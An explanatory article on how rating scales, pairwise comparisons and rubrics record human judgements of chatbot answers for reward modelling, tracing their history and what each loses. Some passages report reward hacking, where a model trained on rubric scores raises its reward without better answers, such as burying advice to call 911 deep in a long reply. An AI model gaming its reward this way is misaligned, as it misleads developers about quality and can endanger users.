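# Structured templates for human feedback and what they cannot capture

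## What are feedback templates and why are they used?

A feedback template is the fixed form in which people record their judgement of what an AI system has produced. Companies that build chatbots and other generative models collect many of these judgements, partly to compare models and partly to train new ones. The people who judge, paid or unpaid, are called annotators. They rarely write their opinions in free prose, and most fill in one of three templates. A rating scale is an ordered set of numbers or labels for scoring one item, such as 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two responses, sometimes with a tie option or a degree of preference. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted. Each criterion gets its own score, and a formula combines the scores. A rubric with only yes-or-no scores is also called a checklist.

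### One answer in three templates

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France and it replies, "Paris is the capital of France, known for the Eiffel Tower." In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Nathan Lambert has an imaginary annotator rate that sentence 4 out of 5.

A pairwise comparison needs a second response. Annotators would probably prefer the longer sentence to the single word "Paris". The annotator in Lambert's lecture prefers a similar reply, which includes a date and mentions the Eiffel Tower, to "Paris" alone.

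To write a rubric, someone has to decide beforehand what a good reply contains. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for naming Paris, 2 for keeping to one sentence and 1 for leaving out facts that nobody requested. A reply that names Paris in one sentence but adds an unrequested fact earns 7 of the 8 points, or 0.875.

Mentioning the Eiffel Tower helped the reply in the comparison but lowered its rubric score by one point. The rating of 4 could have come from someone who liked the mention or someone who didn't, since it doesn't show why the reply missed the fifth point.

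### From the annotator's screen to a trained model

Developers collect judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, but most people can tell a better reply from a worse one, even when they could not have written the better one themselves. Developers can buy these judgements from data vendors. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes a small contract that costs about $500,000 and provides a new batch every week for six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, often a long document full of corner cases, and they expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. The annotator reads a conversation and two possible continuations, then marks the better one. Ordinary users also supply judgements when they press a thumbs-up button or pick one of several images.

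The next step, aggregation, starts to remove detail. In early work by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, annotators marked their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one to strongly favoring the other, with no midpoint. Before training, Anthropic kept only which reply each annotator preferred, not how strongly. Lambert reports the same reduction in other projects. Developers can also reduce ratings to a simple preference by pairing the highest-rated reply to a prompt (the user's request) with a lower-rated one.

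The developer uses these wins and losses to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any reply. Developers need this model because training involves far more replies than annotators could read. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As the chatbot changes, its replies become less like the ones the annotators saw, so developers collect new judgements. Lambert counts fourteen stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2.

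A rubric usually takes another route. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure in which each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. The model in training writes responses to the prompt, and a judge model (a language model that applies a rubric or compares responses in place of a person) gives a yes or no on each criterion. A weighted sum turns these verdicts into one number between 0 and 1, much as in the Paris example, and that number is the reward. "Reward hacking" means raising such a number while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. In this procedure, people exercise their judgement when they write the criteria and set the weights, before there is any response to judge.

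Both routes produce a single number. According to Lambert, the reward model's number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the effects of the annotator's culture and the design of the screen.

### Where the templates came from

All three templates are much older than chatbots. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. An observer compares the same two specimens many times and must pick the better one each time, without the option of calling them equal. The observer may prefer specimen A on one occasion and B on the next, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are. If the choices split evenly, the two specimens are at the same point on the scale. The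 more lopsided the split, the greater the distance between them.

Five years later another psychologist, Rensis Likert, published the scale that bears his name, on which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement. Likert added up the answers to several statements to get one score for an attitude. AI developers use "Likert scale" more loosely, for almost any row of graded options under a single item, including comparisons in which 1 stands for "A much better" and 5 for "B much better".

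The statistics behind today's reward models come from food research. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed their model in 1952 to analyse taste tests. It gives every item a worth, and the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined worth. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the idea back to Ernst Zermelo, who had worked it out for chess competition in 1929. One reason to have tasters compare items rather than mark them is that people use marks differently. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, pointed out that some members of a panel spread their marks over the whole scale while others use only a small part of it. Marks also depend on what else is being tasted. Harrison and Elder, two food researchers whom Bradley quotes, had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples shrink when a third, better sample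 was added, and they called such a scale a "rubber yardstick". Bradley conceded that ranking hides how large a difference was.

Rubrics come from schools, though the word first referred to the red headings in medieval books. In a passage quoted by the software company Turnitin, an educator named Noyes called in 1912 for a standard for pupils' compositions that was "not dependent upon the opinion of any individual". ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article for educators, distinguishes two kinds of scoring that teachers have used since. A holistic scorer considers all the criteria but gives one overall verdict, while an analytic scorer gives a verdict on each criterion and may then add them up. Rubrics in AI work are nearly always analytic, whereas ratings and comparisons usually record a holistic judgement of the response.

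### What structure buys

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) provided evidence for Noyes's complaint. Many readers graded the same set of student papers, and more than half the variability in the grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences.

A template leaves less room for that kind of whim, because every reader has to attend to the same features. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in AI, cites work by Shi and colleagues (2025) in which people judging AI outputs also agreed significantly more with one another once they shared a rubric.

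Uniform records also make mistakes easier to find. If one annotator gives a reply a 2 and another gives it a 5, a supervisor can see at once that something needs a second look, which is much harder with two paragraphs of opinion. Comparisons allow a subtler check. If the items lie along one line, their positions should account for the results of every pair. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called the unit of the 1927 scale "frankly subjective" but valued these "formal checks of internal consistency". Bradley did a similar check on 372 comparisons among four versions of one product, and the model's prediction for every pair was within four preferences of the actual count. In Bradley's experience, when the model didn't fit, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked and that may have swayed the tasters.

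Adding up the results is largely a matter of counting, but the totals can hide differences within a group. Thurstone thought it safe to pool the judgements of many people unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains such a split. Two tasters each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, judging every pair of diets five times, so each diet took part in ten comparisons per taster.

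| | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins with taster 1 (of 10) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Wins with taster 2 (of 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Wins in the pooled data (of 20) | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The first taster almost always rejected the diet that the second liked best, and Bradley attributes the differences in the data to this disagreement. Bradley could see it because each taster's records had been kept separately. The pooled row suggests almost no preference, so anyone who had kept only the totals would have concluded that diet hardly mattered.

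The same is true of a rubric. If the verdict on each criterion is saved with the total score, an auditor can look up why a response lost points. Outsiders can seldom do this because AI companies keep most of their data private. Lambert notes that nobody outside these companies can therefore check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

### Templates in 2025 and 2026

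Automatic rewards work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the known result or run the code against tests. Most requests, such as those for medical advice or an essay, can't be checked this way. Developers first used rubrics to evaluate models on these tasks, and more recently to train them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) traces this shift in work on text and images.

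The largest efforts rely on experts. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, nearly ten for each. Chen and colleagues consider such work too expensive as a general method and catalogue dozens of attempts to have language models draft the criteria instead. Judging responses against the criteria has become very cheap. The judge model in one *Autorubric* (2026) experiment cost about $12 for fifty training steps, using about 320 training prompts with seven or eight expert criteria each. Anyone can read which criteria a response was judged to meet, but no program can prove that those judgments are correct.

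*V-Rubrics* (2026) applies the method to questions about pictures. Its judge model receives the response and the criterion but not the picture, so the criterion must include any details of the picture needed to judge the response. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise the final sum in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* because responses that satisfy different criteria can receive the same reward.

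Most developers who train on human preferences still use comparisons. Arena, a company that sells comparison tests to businesses, grew out of a public website where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers. Its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell these tests. Some developers combine templates. For example, *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses criteria that adapt to the case to guide a comparison between two responses. Developers don't publish how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other models.

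### Reliability and validity

If two teachers mark a stack of essays by counting the words, they will give the same marks, and they will give them again if they repeat the exercise next week. Their marks have high reliability, which means that repeated or independent judgements of the same item match. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality people want to measure, and here it is low because word count is a poor measure of who writes well.

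If the same teachers read the essays properly but have no agreed standard, their marks vary widely, as they did in 1961. Each teacher may be responding to something real in the essay, but a single mark is a weak guide to it, because another reader, or the same reader on another day, would have given a different one. Scores therefore need some consistency before they can accurately reflect anything about an essay.

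Templates reliably push annotators towards consistency. Whether they also make scores reflect the quality of the work more accurately depends on why the annotators disagreed. If the differences came from tiredness, haste or a personal dislike of semicolons, a template that suppresses them makes the score more accurate. But if one annotator noticed a fault that the template has no line for, or two annotators wanted different things for good reasons, the records become tidier and a developer learns less from the score. It is difficult to know which kind of disagreement a template is suppressing, and so whether it is removing something that matters.

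## What does each template record and what does it drop?

### Comparisons

A comparison leaves one fact in the record: this annotator picked this response over that one. To turn many such picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model. Reward models replace each item's worth with its logarithm, called the score, because the formula then needs only a subtraction. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

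P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores until these chances fit the annotators' picks as well as possible.

Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same votes as scores of 102 and 101. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that even with enough comparisons, the estimates approach the true rewards only up to an added constant, so collecting more votes doesn't determine that constant. Statisticians set it by convention, for instance by making all the scores add up to zero. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its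 own free constant. If a poem scores 3 and a piece of tax advice scores 1, the comparisons don't show that the poem is better.

Without a zero point, a developer can't tell a good answer from the better of two bad ones. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct. If a developer generates many drafts and has a reward model pick the best, the user gets the least bad one when every draft is bad. In an experiment in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025), the number of unacceptable answers chosen this way more than doubled as the number of drafts rose from 1 to 32. Rho and Lee propose letting annotators reject every response. Rejection then serves as the zero point, and a positive score means that annotators would sooner accept the response than reject it. The dataset HelpSteer2-Preference already had a label for pairs in which neither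 response was valid, but its makers removed those pairs before training.

Arena's public website has long had a "both are bad" button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that did not change during that period. Voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes by the same person. Over 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat. People apparently raised their standards as they got used to better chatbots, while hardly changing their view of which answer was better. The button therefore records dissatisfaction with both answers, which a forced choice between them would lose, but the standard for "bad" changes over time.

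A pick doesn't show how much better the winner was, either. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better answer in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model bases the gap between two answers on how predictable the choice is, so it assigns both pairs about the same gap, even though the health choice matters much more.

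Some researchers try to recover the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) infers it from how quickly annotators answer and how much they agree, though both signals are noisy. Others ask annotators to grade how strong their preference is and record their grades. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on such grades predicted the annotator's grade to within one step about 85% of the time.

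Annotators' reasons are missing too, which makes an even split hard to interpret. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are close in quality from pairs in which a large difference is hard to see. For example, annotators can split evenly between a sound answer and a fluent one with a subtle error because half of them missed the error. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality.

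Missed differences can even put the scores in the wrong order. In an example of Xing's, A is the best of three answers and C is the worst, but C's faults are much easier to notice next to B than next to A. With 100 votes on each pair, the example comes to roughly these counts:

| Pair | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
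| B against C | 88 | 12 |

The majority is right every time. But when every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry scores are in the same order as total wins, so B gets the highest score, with 128 wins to A's 120.

Xing found inconsistencies in Arena's results that are too large to be chance and that giving each model a single score cannot reproduce. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) gives an example from two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The larger version won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive matchups, but their results against other models implied that it would win 60.3%. One explanation is that similar models differ in only a few respects, so the better one wins more consistently, while a choice between dissimilar models is more a matter of taste.

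### Ratings

A rating scores one response at a time, so an annotator who gives two answers 1 out of 5 records that both are bad. But the numbers are ordinal, meaning they order responses without fixing the distance between steps. Nobody has established that going from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5.

Averaging ratings treats the steps between labels as equal. Suppose two annotators give one response 3 and 3, and another response 2 and 5. The second response has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if a response becomes usable at 3, the labels 1 to 5 might be worth 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8. Then the first response averages 6 and the second 4.5. Both sets of values keep the labels in order, and nothing in the ratings shows which set is right.

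Annotators also use the labels differently, as Bradley saw among tasters. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe two reviewers scoring papers from 0 to 1. One never scores below 0.6 and the other never above 0.4, so the lenient reviewer's worst paper outscores the strict reviewer's best. The mismatch can also be irregular, so that one reviewer's 0.2 means the same as another's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9. Subtracting each person's average would correct for steady leniency but not for irregular differences. John Langford, programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012, tried adjusting reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

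With enough overlapping ratings, a statistician can estimate each rater's severity separately and adjust for it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this for hate speech, and all the language models it examined flagged content more readily than the median person. Raters may also leave part of a scale unused. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model used three of five labels across fifty judgements, while one person used four and another used all five. A person's narrow range might reflect the material or a habit, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

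Finally, a scale can't record differences above its top score, which is called a ceiling effect. If the top score is 5 and two responses both seem to deserve at least that, both get a 5, though a side-by-side choice could still separate them. Generous raters make the problem worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite research by Filippas and colleagues (2022) on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality, so a high score became a weaker reason to hire someone.

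### Rubrics

To combine the verdicts on a rubric's k criteria, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics are scored on the same scale. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights. The version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a response credit for each fault it avoids.

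A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record degree. If the criterion is whether the response mentions side effects, a vague half-sentence and a careful paragraph both get 1. A quality that nobody listed adds nothing to the score, even if it is obvious to a reader. When scorers give grades instead of yes or no, their scores on different criteria may not be independent judgements, because a good overall impression can raise all of them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures this "halo" as the correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what real ability explains.

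Summing the weights also lets a response make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. Gunjal and colleagues give a weight of 1.0 to criteria labelled "Essential", 0.7 to "Important" ones and 0.3 to "Optional" ones. A response can therefore miss an essential criterion and still score well, because meeting one important criterion and one optional one adds the same 1.0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how their rubric scores changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that lost its most important advice but gained a medical term could therefore score higher than the original.

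One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only when the response meets all of them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the whole rubric to a judge model and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This did better overall in their tests than the fixed sum, but it reduces the rubric to a single rating, and a reader can't tell how much each criterion counted.

### One chest-pain question, two winners

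The following example is invented. A woman tells a chatbot that her father has chest pain and asks what to do. Answer A opens by telling her to call an ambulance, then explains when aspirin is suitable, and stops. Answer B is a long list that covers possible symptoms, questions about her father's medical history, aspirin and a disclaimer, with the instruction to call an ambulance somewhere in the middle. A judge model scores both answers with this rubric:

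| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Covers aspirin | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes warning symptoms | 2 | No | Yes |
| Asks about medical history | 2 | No | Yes |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1 | No | Yes |
| Score | 12 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

Ten annotators then compare the two answers, and seven prefer A. The Bradley-Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds, which here is ln(7/3) = 0.85 in favour of A. Training on these comparisons would push a model towards A, whereas training on the rubric would push it towards B.

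Neither record includes where in the answer the call appears, which probably decided the matter. The rubric could have included it, but only if its author had thought to add a criterion such as "the call comes first". The comparisons may reflect it, but a developer who sees seven votes to three can't tell whether the seven were thinking of the hidden instruction or simply liked short answers, or whether the other three valued the extra detail or were skimming. The same split would also produce a gap of 0.85 between two birthday poems, where the choice matters much less.

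Ratings wouldn't have filled these gaps. If an annotator had given A a 4 and B a 3, a developer would know that this person found both answers passable and A somewhat better but, as with the Paris reply, wouldn't know why.

In practice the record would usually contain less than this, because preference datasets typically have a single comparison for each pair of responses, according to Whitfill and Slocum. A dataset that used one of these ten annotators, chosen at random, would have a 30% chance of recording that B was better, with no sign that most of the annotators disagreed.

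The buried instruction is realistic. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an answer from a model trained on rubric scores in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

### Are comparisons enough to find the best model?

The chest-pain answers differ in importance as well as order. Ordinal data record only the order of answers, while cardinal data record the size of the differences between them. Two papers from 2025 argue that ordinal data limit what a developer can learn, however much the developer collects.

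Whitfill and Slocum assume a single developer whose preferences among whole models meet four conditions. The developer can compare any two models, has no circular preferences, doesn't switch abruptly after a tiny change, and doesn't reverse a preference when both models are mixed in equal proportion with a third. Under these conditions, the value of a model is a sum of rewards over all its answers. They also assume that training can reach only some models, so improving one answer may make another worse.

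The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a question about style. A developer who cares more about the medical question wants the first model, while one who cares more about style wants the second. Both developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their annotators would produce identical comparisons. A training method that uses only these comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would still be identical for both developers.

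Whitfill and Slocum observed such trade-offs when they followed 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average result improved, but 27% of the examples ended up worse than at the start.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) generously assume unlimited, perfectly accurate comparisons and unlimited computing power. They make more restrictive assumptions about the model. They assume that post-training teaches it no new abilities and only changes which existing strategy it applies to which request, that there are far more possible requests than strategies, and that the model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every request.

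They treat the requests as voters and the strategies as candidates. Suppose a model must use one strategy for three requests, with these values (the numbers are illustrative and follow the pattern of an example in the paper):

| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

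Under the Borda count, a strategy gets two points for each request where it ranks first and one point for each where it ranks second. Earlier research found that standard training on human preferences amounts to this voting rule. The Borda count selects A, although C is the most valuable. C never ranks first, and the rankings don't show how narrowly it loses.

Zhao and colleagues then prove a general version. For any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some goal for which the best reachable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often real goals are so unfavourable. They think reasoning is one unfavourable area, because a model that stops to recheck its work looks slower on any single easy problem. They asked a language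 model to act as the annotator on 50 questions, each with two correct answers. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. They did not test whether people would choose the same way.

Real comparisons contain errors, which split the votes, and Thurstone's method uses this split to estimate the strength of a preference. Zhao and colleagues argue that a developer would need to know exactly how disagreement depends on strength, which nobody can check from the votes. They also prove that some Bradley-Terry data are still insufficient. If a response's chance of winning is its share of the two responses' combined value, values of 1 and 2 produce the same split as values of 100 and 200, so the votes don't show which request has more at stake.

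Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to collect cardinal data. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, they asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with the other. The method assumes that the value of a dollar stays constant for each annotator, and it rescales each person's figures to account for differences in generosity. The annotators reported that the question added about 6 to 10% to their time.

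In a small test with 401 cases, training on the amounts selected the model that the annotator preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In full training, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Training on the amounts did better on differences of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is roughly what one would hope for if the amounts direct training towards the errors that matter, but the gain in substance is small.

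The main objection to cardinal data is that people are bad at producing it. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave people seven tasks, such as judging distances between cities, either as numbers to estimate or as pairs to compare. They converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks and took less time. For distances, the error rate was 17% with direct comparisons and 46% with converted estimates. People evidently don't compare two things by first scoring each one accurately. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are preferable when their errors are rare enough to make up for providing less information than scores. Whitfill and Slocum's question partly avoids the problem, since annotators see both answers and put a price on the difference.

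Noisy scores can still be useful. Wang and Shah consider two papers randomly assigned to two reviewers, one paper each. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it leads by 0.7. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, that one leads by 0.5. The lead is larger when the better paper has the higher score, and this holds for any two reviewers who would each put the papers in the correct order. Someone who picks the higher-scoring paper more often when the lead is large will therefore be right more than half the time. With one of the rules that Wang and Shah suggest, the success rate in this example is about 52%, slightly better than guessing. Rankings offer no advantage over guessing here, because each reviewer saw only one paper. Wang and Shah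 limit the argument to careful reviewing and exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

Developers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. *GOPO* (2026) trains a model on the order of its responses and ignores the size of the rewards, on the grounds that a reward model fitted to comparisons gives no reason to trust the sizes. Zhao and colleagues prefer to add a little cardinal data to a large set of comparisons. They cite a voting-theory result in which a few judgements of strength keep the loss within a fixed factor, however many strategies there are. The judgements can be as simple as flagging an especially poor response. For the chest-pain question, one annotator could mark answer B as dangerous.

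## Does the verdict change when the template changes?

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have shown that people can prefer one option when they respond in one form and the other when they respond in another. An annotator who gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 3 might therefore pick B when the two appear side by side. Developers who turn ratings into comparisons assume that the annotator would pick A. A change in recorded judgements that comes from the design of the task, while the items stay the same, is an instrument effect.

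### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

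The students chose the safe bet about half the time but put a higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. Of the students, 127 reversed their preference every time they chose the safe bet, later pricing the long shot higher. In 42.5% of all cases, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and in only 3.1% they did the opposite. Carelessness doesn't explain this imbalance, because it would have produced mistakes in both directions. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed, so they weren't simply indifferent between the bets.

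Reversals were less common when students named a buying price, but they persisted when 14 students played for real money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found them again among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

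Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss. In the first experiment, participants didn't adjust enough, and their prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above what the bets were worth. A choice between two bets has no such starting number. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, changing the amount to win affected prices but not choices, while changing the amount to lose affected choices but not prices.

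Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) generalized this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposing that the weight of each attribute depends on the form of the response. They contrasted choice with matching, where people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. Someone might, for example, state the salary at which a job with a long commute would be as good as one close to home. Matching forces people to work out a trade-off, while in a choice they can go by whichever attribute matters most to them, so that attribute gets more weight than in matching.

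Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the main attribute most often when they chose between options or stated how strongly they preferred one, and least often when they matched options or gave a value in money. Rating scales fell in between. The betting experiments therefore probably exaggerate the difference between rating and comparing. They bear more directly on Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to have annotators price the difference between two answers.

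### Seeing one option or two

A rating also usually differs from a comparison because the annotator sees only one item. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated this difference by asking students for a price whether they saw one item or two. The students imagined shopping for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller one offered somewhat more. This second difference was statistically weak, but the shift between the two conditions was clear.

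Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while anyone can see that a torn cover is a fault. The number of entries is hard to evaluate alone, so it has little influence until a second dictionary provides a yardstick. Hsee tested the idea with two candidates for a programming job. The students knew what their own university's grades meant, on a scale up to 5, but had little idea how many programs in a language called KY an experienced person would have written. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average salaries they offered:

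| | 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Candidate seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The same thing could happen with chatbot answers. An annotator rating a single answer about a drug can easily spot a spelling mistake but may not know whether six side effects make a complete list. The list looks short when the annotator sees it next to an answer that lists nine. According to Hsee and colleagues, an attribute is easier to evaluate on its own when people know its average or range. Developers can give annotators this information by showing them a sample answer for each point on the scale.

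The original betting experiments changed both the kind of response and the number of items shown, since students chose between two bets but priced them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated the two. Its participants preferred riskier gambles when they saw the gambles one at a time and less risky ones when they saw them together, whether they were choosing or pricing. This suggests that the number of items shown at once can matter more than the kind of response.

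### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested both templates on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of that period. Some annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Others compared the same answers in pairs and could call them equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, did both tasks too. Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 against a 4 became a win and two 5s became a tie. The results differed from the direct comparisons in 59.4% of 500 human cases and 58% of about 42,000 AI cases. (The paper's introduction has these two figures the other way round.)

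This sounds as if the templates gave opposite verdicts more often than not, but most of the mismatches involve a tie:

| Ratings against direct comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie under both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie under one, winner under the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties were likely because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left only three scores to separate them. GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons had another source of ties. Bansal and colleagues gave it each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if its pick changed. Some of its ties therefore reflect sensitivity to order and may not mean that it rated the two answers equally good.

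True reversals are much rarer than the headline figures suggest, but they aren't negligible. When both templates produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of the human cases and 38% of the AI cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Thirteen people did the ratings and a different 13 did the comparisons, so it is hard to say how much of the human disagreement comes from the template. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others using the same template. The two matched 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side recorded a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons matched about 63% of the time, so changing both the template and the people produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. The template may still have had some effect, because the 63% compares two combined verdicts,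 which should match better than one person's verdict and a group's.

Annotators' written explanations suggest what changed. In one task, the chatbot had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. One answer was short and broke some of the rules. The other told a longer story about an orange and broke more of them. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the story, and one explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it". Three people who rated the story gave it 2, 1 and 2 and mostly listed the rules it broke, while the short answer got 4, 4 and 5. It seems that raters checked each answer against the instructions, whereas people comparing the answers judged them against each other. But the paper's abstract describes an opposite example, in which raters rewarded a dense answer and people comparing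 answers preferred accuracy, so the examples don't establish that either template consistently favours one quality.

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings for two answers shown together. These disagreed with the ratings of answers shown separately in 58% of 500 cases, even though both used a scale of 1 to 7. As in Hsee's experiments, seeing a second item was enough to change the result.

The template also affected which system looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 drafts from Alpaca-7B for 553 new prompts. People then judged the chosen drafts against answers from another model, using either template. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate:

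| How people judged the drafts | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

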